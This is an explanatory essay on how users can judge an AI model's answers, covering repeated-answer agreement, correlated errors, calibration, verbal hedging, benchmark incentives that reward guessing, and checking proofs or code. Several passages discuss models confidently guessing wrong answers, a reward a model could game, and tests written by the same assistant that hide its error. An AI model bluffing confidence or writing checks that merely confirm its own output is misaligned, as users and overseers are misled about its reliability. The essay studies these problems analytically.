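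How often a unanimous answer is right depends on the model. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 slightly different wordings for each person. GPT-4 gave the right date 54% of the time overall, but 91% of the time when all 32 wordings produced the same date. Falcon-7B, a much weaker model, gave the same date for every wording for 20 people, but only one of those dates was right. Agreement is therefore much better evidence when the model knows the subject, and a user may not know whether it does.

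Newer systems show a similar but smaller gap. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four systems on legal documents. When all twelve of a system's answers matched, they were right between 80% and 92% of the time, depending on the system. The system with the most unanimous answers also had the highest error rate on them.

An engineer's informal test, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, had more encouraging results. Four recent models estimated the total playing time in a season of eight sports leagues, five times each in two rounds, and the more consistent the five answers were, the closer they came to the truth (R² = 0.94). Part of this correlation comes from how consistency and accuracy were measured, since one wild guess among five lowers both. When the assistant's memory was on, its answers in different chats became artificially consistent, so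 anyone comparing repeated answers should turn memory off first.

Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computing as generating one, before counting the comparisons between them. A method that needs less computing trains a small program called a probe to predict the semantic entropy from the model's internal state, without generating extra answers. On the hard medical questions, the probe's AUROC was only 0.61. The benefit of voting is also modest. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) ran eight models with public weights eight times on each of 1,171 problems. Voting over eight answers instead of taking one removed about a quarter of the errors on a standard set of math problems, and between 9% and 16% on other tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that generating five answers made no meaningful difference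 to performance on questions from the US law school admission test.

### The mistakes that agreement hides

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch only what they call *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one try to the next. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes answers "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D". The researchers say the method doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception from its training data or always reasons wrongly in the same way. In those cases every answer contains the same error, so drawing a hundred answers instead of ten would measure more precisely what the model tends to say but wouldn't reveal the error.

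Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well errors can be detected with semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers vary in meaning. They call an error *self-consistent* if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, depending on the model and the questions, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It can do worse than guessing because self-consistent errors have complete agreement by definition, while some right answers vary a little. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary, but about as many self-consistent errors as small models, or slightly more.

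*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) gives evidence on how much of a current model's error is of this kind. The researchers gave finance questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, with three versions of each alteration. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or above as high.

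| Consistency of the answers | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong nearly six times as often as highly consistent ones. But 90% of all answers were highly consistent, and they included 60% of the errors. A user who accepted only these answers would cut the error rate by a third and would have no warning about the errors that remained. In 78% of those remaining errors, every version of the question produced the same wrong answer. These figures don't measure pure repetition, because one of the ten alterations reversed the question's meaning and so called for a different answer.

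Agreement is a worse guide on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each medical question. On three standard tests, all eight agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a test written to challenge experts, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were wrong.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found something similar in 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which is now old. On 77% of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the largest model's answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions, hardly better than its 52% error rate overall. According to Althoubi, when Ding shuffled the order of the options, the majority answer's accuracy dropped from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement must have come from a preference for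 a position in the list. For this reason, it helps to change the order each time a multiple-choice question is repeated.

Many current assistants write out their reasoning before they answer. Althoubi tested two models with this reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else the same. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the tries were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. But the chance that two wrong answers matched rose in all ten comparisons. On the graduate-level science questions, it rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. A reasoning assistant is therefore less likely to give the office worker a wrong figure, but if it does, she is more likely to see that figure again when she repeats the question.

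Giving the model new information can make it drop some of these errors. In *Unanimously Wrong*, researchers repeated the questions that had received unanimous answers and added documents that supported another answer. The main model then dropped 14% to 27% of its wrong answers but only 3% to 6% of its right ones. When they only told it to argue the opposite side, it changed none of its 746 unanimous answers. So a user who suspects a repeated error is more likely to get the assistant to drop it by providing an outside source, such as the IRS tax table, than by asking it to think again.

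### Would another company's assistant catch the error?

If two models learned different mistakes, comparing their answers could reveal those mistakes. Tan and colleagues found some support for this among older models with public weights. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B also consistently gave that answer in only 9.6% of cases.

Other comparisons give less reason to trust agreement between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models matched more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they picked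 the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Users don't usually know in advance which model will be best.

Researchers can use the formula for effective sample size again to measure how much shared errors matter, replacing repeats with advisers and ρ with r, the average correlation between the advisers' errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each, decide which of two responses was better. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206. The formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the published figure.

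Stronger models shared more of their errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, the average correlation between errors was 0.56. That makes the three models worth about 1.4 independent judges (3 / 2.12). They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three older models had a correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, making them worth only about 1.2 independent judges. Forecasting errors always overlap somewhat, because surprising events catch everyone out, but the correlation for human forecasters is usually only about 0.1 to 0.3.

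A higher effective number doesn't mean a more accurate verdict. One good adviser is more reliable than many poor ones, and adding a second good one may help little. On the same 400 pairs of responses, the majority vote of the ten small judges was right 60% of the time, counting ties as errors. The three strong judges were right 92% of the time on average individually, and 93% of the time when their votes were combined.

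The formula also can't tell a user how far to trust a unanimous answer, since the same average correlation can arise in different ways. Suppose ten advisers each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and all ten agree:

| How the advisers' errors are related | Chance that the unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | about 1 in a million |
| r = 0.206, because questions vary smoothly in difficulty | 0.6% |
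| r = 0.206, because all ten answer as one on about a fifth of the questions | 14% |

The middle row assumes a beta distribution of difficulty, like the one Wang fitted to models' results but with a different shape. In the bottom row, the advisers share a blind spot, and most of the unanimous verdicts come from questions on which ten answers give no more information than one. Hossain and colleagues also conclude that the average correlation is not enough, and they recommend checking a panel on a small set of questions with known answers to see which errors its members share.

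### Why good advisers often disagree

Disagreement among assistants can be less alarming than it looks. Under Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, if independent advisers each have a better than even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as their number grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that the chance of a visible split, with at least two advisers on each side, also approaches 100%. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the user will see a split 61% of the time.

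They also worked out when splits become more common than correct majorities. If each adviser is right with probability p, every extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)) and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p. These factors are equal at p = 0.8. Above that accuracy, a correct majority is always more likely than a split, but below it splits eventually catch up, with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and six at 60%.

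A narrow split should still lower the user's confidence. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time on average, but only 84% of the time when the vote is 8–6. Only the two-vote lead matters, just as only the difference between heads and tails mattered for Griffin and Tversky's biased coin. An 8–6 vote is therefore as strong as evidence as the same answer from two such advisers.

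Condorcet's jury theorem supports trusting a majority only when each adviser is more likely than not to be right on the particular question, and a good average doesn't guarantee that. When each adviser is more likely to be wrong, adding advisers makes a wrong majority more likely. Real assistants also share errors. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, correlated advisers disagreed less often than independent ones, and they could be unanimously wrong more often. When all the answers agree, the question may be easy or the assistants may share a mistake, and a user can't tell which from the agreement alone.

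### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect seems to be common. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people systematically neglected correlations when combining information from several sources. Sasahara and colleagues cite other experiments in which both individuals and small groups did the same.

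Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this could affect someone who uses AI advice. They give the example of a doctor who doesn't realize that an AI's recommendation already reflects a key test result. Suppose the doctor starts with even odds that a patient has a disease, and the test raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI's estimate, based only on the same test, is also 80%. A doctor who treats this as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure when the correct figure is still 80%.

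In the model, the harm depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When the overlap is small, the advice helps even a person who ignores the overlap. When it is medium, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a good enough one improves them. When it is large, the person should never combine the AI's advice with their own judgment, but should decide alone if the AI is weak and leave the decision to the AI if it is strong.

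These are theoretical results about a person who ignores the overlap completely and never learns. They also concern overlap between a person and an AI, whereas someone who opens five chats has to judge the overlap between the AI's answers. This second kind of overlap may be even harder to see, because each chat looks like a fresh opinion.

### What do people do when they see several answers?

In one experiment, 252 people said which European country they thought had the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three AI-written passages, each arguing for either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. The table covers people who first answered correctly and then read passages favoring Germany, and people who first answered incorrectly and then read passages favoring the United Kingdom.

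| Passages | Number of people | Ended with the passages' main answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15 | 93% |
| Two or three, all agreeing | 42 | 95% |
| Three, split two to one | 54 | 70% |

A single passage persuaded nearly everyone, so agreement among several could add almost nothing. Of the 16 people who started with the right answer and then read two or three passages that all favored Germany, 15 changed to Germany. A dissenting passage made people more independent, but no better at telling who was right. They followed the majority 71% of the time when it was correct and 69% when it was incorrect. However, the final question was part of a reading test, so some participants may have reported what the passages said without believing it.

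Conflicting passages also led people to rate the AI as less capable and to understand the text slightly better, though the gain in understanding was clear only with two passages, not with three. One participant who read three was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". But the passages were supposed to come from the same AI, so their agreement didn't justify confidence the way agreement between independent witnesses would.

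In the study by Swoopes and colleagues, the 19 people who saw ten replies at once gave similar reasons in interviews, although their questionnaires showed no significant effect. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another thought that ten matching replies suggested a reliable source or database. Conflicting replies made some participants doubt the system, but one thought these replies showed how much the system knew.

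Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if a model produced the wrong answer more often than the right one. Their puzzle about the three girls came close to this, since most of GPT-4's ten replies opened with the wrong name.

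## Can a model tell you how likely this answer is to be right?

Asking the assistant how confident it is in an answer is quicker than comparing its answers across several chats. Suppose the assistant tells the office worker that her tax is $2,789 and that it is 95% sure. The 95% helps her only if answers given at that confidence are nearly always right, and if the assistant gives lower percentages when it is likely to be wrong.

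### Calibration and discrimination

An assistant is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well its confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help you choose which answers to check.

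Three hypothetical assistants each get 80 of 100 answers right. The first gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. The second gives 80 of its answers a 95% chance, and 76 of those are right. It gives the other 20 a 20% chance, and four of those are right. The third has the same answers as the second, but gives 99% instead of 95% and 90% instead of 20%.

| What the assistant says | Average confidence | AUROC | Brier score | Errors left after checking the 20 least confident answers |
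|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 16 |
| 95% or 20% | 80% | 0.88 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 99% or 90% | 97% | 0.88 | 0.17 | 4 |

AUROC measures discrimination alone. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so the third assistant gets the worst score, even though its confidence is as useful as the second's for deciding what to check.

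Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. Someone who had checked enough of the third assistant's answers could learn to read 99% as 95% and 90% as 20%. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) mentions automatic methods that make similar corrections using questions with known answers. No such conversion can help with the first assistant, because it gives the same number to right and wrong answers.

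A forecast made before the assistant answers can't do better than pᵢ, the chance of success on that question. If the repeat correlation ρ is 0, pᵢ is the same for every question, and the best such forecast is always 80%. With ρ at 0.5, a forecaster who knew every pᵢ would get a Brier score of (1 − ρ)p(1 − p), or 0.08. A signal that comes after the answer can do better, because it can show that the model happened to draw an unlikely answer.

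### Reading the word probabilities

A model computes probabilities for its next token anyway, so one source of a confidence figure is to read them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this for multiple-choice questions in three steps:

1. Give the model the question and its options, and have it reply with one letter.
2. Read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D.
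3. Rescale them to add up to 1.

If the model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.40, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the rest to other tokens, its confidence in A is 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%. For short written answers, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and compared the probabilities it gave those two words.

These probabilities can be well calibrated, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text and is penalized for assigning the wrong probabilities. If it consistently gave one group of texts too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would improve its score, so training tends to remove the error. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which the paper reproduces, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after this stage.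 Later training, which rewards a model for producing preferred answers, can make calibration worse.

Word probabilities measure how likely a piece of wording is, which isn't quite the same as how likely it is to be true. Two wordings of the same answer can split the probability between them, so each looks doubtful. A model that nearly always uses the tax brackets will give $2,789 a high probability, whether or not that figure is right. When an assistant writes out its working first, the probability of the final figure may only show that the figure follows from the working. Ordinary users usually can't see these probabilities.

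### Asking the model

Anyone can ask an assistant how sure it is. In a typical research version of this, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave the model a question, the options and its own earlier answer, and asked it to pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

When you ask a model how likely its answer is to be right, its reply is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that training text teaches a model what confident people sound like, but not how often they turn out to be right. That claim is probably too strong. According to research described in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models form a confidence signal while writing an answer and retrieve it when asked. The signal contains information that the token probabilities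 don't.

Stated confidence is much more useful from some models than from others. The same paper reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. For these models, the spread of the token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated confidence does.

Larger models can do far better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. A quarter of the questions were close to unanswerable, such as what color a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would have a Brier score of about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini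 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all of its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%.

A good Brier score can come from high accuracy alone, so it helps to compare each score with the one that the same accuracy would produce if every answer were given the same probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by saying 82.7% every time. Its stated probabilities improved on that score by a little over a quarter. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 with only 70.5% accuracy. Always saying 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's stated probabilities cut the score in half, though one volunteer is very little evidence about people in general. The models also lost points because they tended to say 25% on the unanswerable questions even when they guessed right much more often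 than that.

In one study from *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people's confidence in each of their answers to trivia questions appeared unrelated to whether the answer was right. The confidence ratings of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet all separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's did, though not especially well, and most of the models were overconfident.

A model can be accurate on a subject and still report confidence figures that don't help identify which of its answers are right. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate model, but the correlation between its reported confidence and its accuracy was −0.09, which is not significantly different from zero. Gemini 2.5's was −0.07. A doctor who used these figures to decide which answers to check would have done about as well choosing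 at random.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also train probes, the small programs described earlier that read a model's internal activity, to predict directly whether an answer is right. They have the model answer many questions with known answers, record the list of numbers it computes each time, and label each answer right or wrong. They fit one weight for each position in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. For a new answer, the probe computes the same sum and converts it to a probability.

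*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' activity contains well-calibrated information about accuracy that a simple probe of this kind can read. The models' stated confidence depended on a different pattern of activity, almost unrelated to the first (their similarity was below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). So an assistant may state 95% confidence even when a probe could detect that the answer is doubtful. When the researchers used the probe's estimate to adjust a model's activity as it stated its confidence, the stated figures became much better calibrated in all the models they tested.

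Because a probe learns from answers labeled right or wrong, it could in principle catch an error that the model repeats every time, which comparing repeated answers can't do. But it needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial assistants don't have. Someone also has to check the answers it learns from, and it may work less well on questions unlike the ones it was trained on.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

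Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Much current training rewards a model only for getting the right answer, so it doesn't penalize a wrong guess more when the model was confident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a reward with a second part that penalizes high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones.

An obvious worry is that the model will learn to cheat. It could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence, and avoid the penalty altogether. Suppose, though, that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap that the Brier score uses. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the model's expected penalty is lowest when it states p, and is then p(1 − p). Its expected reward is:

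p − p(1 − p) = p²

A deliberately wrong answer scores 0, while an answer with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.16 and one with a 90% chance scores 0.81. The model therefore does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

This shows that the reward creates the right incentives, but training may still fail to produce the behavior. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to teach a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state confidence figures that reflect how much its repeated answers agree. The planned experiment gave a negative result, and the method worked only after the researchers changed it.

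### Why guessing pays

Sometimes an assistant's most useful answer is "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They compare this to a student in an exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn zero, a student with even a 1% chance of being right should guess. Most AI benchmarks work the same way. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they end up favoring versions that guess.

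In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns show points per 100 questions with a penalty of zero, one or three points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
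| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

Ordinary accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right 21.8% of the time and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower ranking wasn't due to less knowledge.

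The remedy is a penalty large enough to make a bad guess costly. Suppose the test designer wants answers only when the model's confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a chance p of being right, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, which cancels, leaving p > t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. One that is 70% sure would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. At exactly 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score.

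Kalai and colleagues also want the test to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. A model may therefore respond to the penalty and still badly misjudge how likely its answers are to be right.

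The researchers also had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. With the standard wording of the questions, GPT-5's errors fell from about 44% to 14%. Its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this change.

Benchmark incentives can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declines most of these questions, while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Stating the penalty also works better in a test than in daily use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely give an assistant a confidence threshold. The office worker doesn't say how much a wrong tax figure would cost her, so the assistant has to estimate that as well.

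### Are models getting better at it?

Rabanser and colleagues also measured calibration and discrimination in their tests of AI agents by having each agent rate its confidence that it had succeeded after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in the more recent models, with Claude models among the best on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where agents research open-ended questions. Some of the newest models had worse discrimination on GAIA than older ones.

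Calibration can improve without discrimination because it is easier to achieve. A model that gave 95% confidence for every answer but was right 70% of the time would become calibrated by giving 70% instead. Its confidence still wouldn't help the user tell which answers were wrong. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately worked on calibration, and that discrimination needs the same attention.

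The improvement is probably real, but calibration scores are reliable only if the answer key is correct. When the researchers removed the airline tasks with known errors, most agents' calibration scores improved, because the faulty answer keys had made agents look overconfident when they were right. On GAIA, both calibration and discrimination were slightly worse on harder questions, where users most need them.

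Current assistants are newer than any in these comparisons, and their confidence figures may be better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A user can't easily test this, because calibration is itself a kind of track record. If an assistant's "95%" answers are right only 85% of the time, a user who checks 20 of them will find at most one error 18% of the time, and may conclude that the figure is accurate. Researchers can test a confidence figure on thousands of questions and publish the result, which is an advantage over an ordinary track record, but the result applies only to that model and to similar questions.

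### What do users take from the wording?

Most assistants don't show the probability that an answer is right unless someone asks, so users judge from the text how sure the assistant is. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this. Their 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the questions themselves. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the model assigned to its own words and with whether the answers were right.

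When participants read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were. Their judgments were also a worse guide to which answers were right than the models' word probabilities. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

Some of the overestimation may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected the models to do as well as they would on an ordinary mix of questions would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were worse than the models' probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are also old.

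The researchers then had the models write explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the models' word probabilities, participants' estimates were better calibrated, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Users can evidently use a good signal if the assistant puts it into words.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

How an assistant words its uncertainty also matters. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. In two groups, half of the answers contained a hedge, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

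People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The researchers attached hedges to right and wrong answers equally, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were right. Hedging still helped, because the system was no better than a coin toss and participants could look up the answers elsewhere. In that situation, almost anything that makes people more careful will help. If an assistant were right 95% of the time, hedging at random would mostly make people doubt correct answers. The experiment shows that hedges change what people do, but it can't show that a real assistant's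 hedges would steer them toward the right answers.

Hedging can also make an assistant seem more trustworthy than it is. Kim and colleagues warn that users may trust a system more when it admits doubt, because it seems more human or more open. They cite marketing research by Oba and Berger in which people found personal hedges such as "I feel like" more persuasive than impersonal ones such as "It feels like". In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, personal hedges instead reduced agreement with the system. Hedges can evidently make people more or less likely to accept an answer, and a model can produce them whether or not the doubt is justified.

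The danger is greatest with unhedged answers. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and hedges a quarter of its answers at random. Its unhedged answers are still right only 80% of the time, but a user who has seen it admit doubt may assume it would have done so again if necessary. Even if it hedged half of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, 10 of every 90 unhedged answers would be wrong. To be safe, the user needs to know how many errors come without a warning, which the wording of a single answer can't show.

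### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Users also look for clues in the rest of the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and math questions while thinking aloud. They treated contradictions in an explanation as a sign that the answer might be unreliable, and looked for sources to check the details.

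The researchers then tested these features on 308 people, who answered difficult questions with help from an invented model called Theta. Theta's answers varied in whether they were right, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. These explanations give reasons why an answer might be correct, and a model can write one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. If the assistant tells the office worker how it applied each tax bracket to reach $2,789, every step of the arithmetic may be correct even if that answer is wrong.

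Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was none. Training an assistant to write more consistent explanations without making its answers more accurate could therefore remove one of the few warnings that users notice.

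Unlike the other signals here, a source gives the user something to check outside the model. A link to the IRS tax table would let the office worker find $2,792 for herself, however confident the assistant was about $2,789. But assistants sometimes cite sources that don't exist or don't support the answer, and people have to open the link to find this out. In the 2024 experiment with the medical questions, participants rarely clicked on the links.

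## What should decide whether to act on one answer?

The office worker doesn't have to judge the assistant if she can check its answer. She can look up whether her tax is $2,792 or $2,789 in the IRS table, so she doesn't need the assistant's track record. But such a check may cover only part of what a user wants to know.

### What a computer can check in a proof

In November 2026, mathematicians had to decide whether to believe a proof that nobody could read in full. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct on four grounds:

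1. The formal statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

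None of this depends on how good Claude usually is at mathematics. Sutherland (2026) used Claude Code to run checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The verdicts came from the checking programs, which anyone else could run. It would be worrying if Claude had judged the proof itself.

A program can't tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so a person has to read it. That takes reading about twenty lines, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the statement clause by clause. Even short statements can be wrong. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that stated the hypothesis in Lean. According to the web page, the first version Loeffler announced failed to exclude the number 1, where the zeta function has no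 value. Lean requires a value there anyway, and if it had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a trivial reason. It happened to be about −0.977, so the omission did no harm.

The checking programs can have bugs, too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spate of bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend using several checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

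A user can conclude much less when nobody has done all four checks. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that many of the proofs had Lean versions and that more would follow. About 45% of the papers had some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such code.

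OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that papers with Lean code are more reliable. There was only one error, and since 55% of the papers had no code, it could easily have fallen among them by chance. A better reason to trust checked proofs is that Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

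Lean code can also prove something other than a paper's main result. Of 290 results with code, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper presents a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem.

Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that many papers still hadn't been through all the tests, though it saw no reason to expect failures. Some statements are also much longer than twenty lines. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand what the company Axiom proved when it formalized a famous classification in group theory.

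### Tests and quotations

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. Suppose the assistant writes a program to calculate the office worker's tax, and she tests it with an income of $26,025. The printed table taxes all incomes from $26,000 up to $26,050 as if they were $26,025, so a program that wrongly uses the brackets instead of the table still gets the right answer, $2,792, and passes. It would also pass at $150,000, because the IRS has people with incomes that high calculate their tax from the brackets. It would fail at $26,000, where the brackets give a lower tax than the table.

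Passing a test is therefore evidence only about that case and others the program handles the same way. If the assistant also wrote the tests, it may have used the brackets to work out the expected results, and the program would then pass at $26,000 with the wrong answer.

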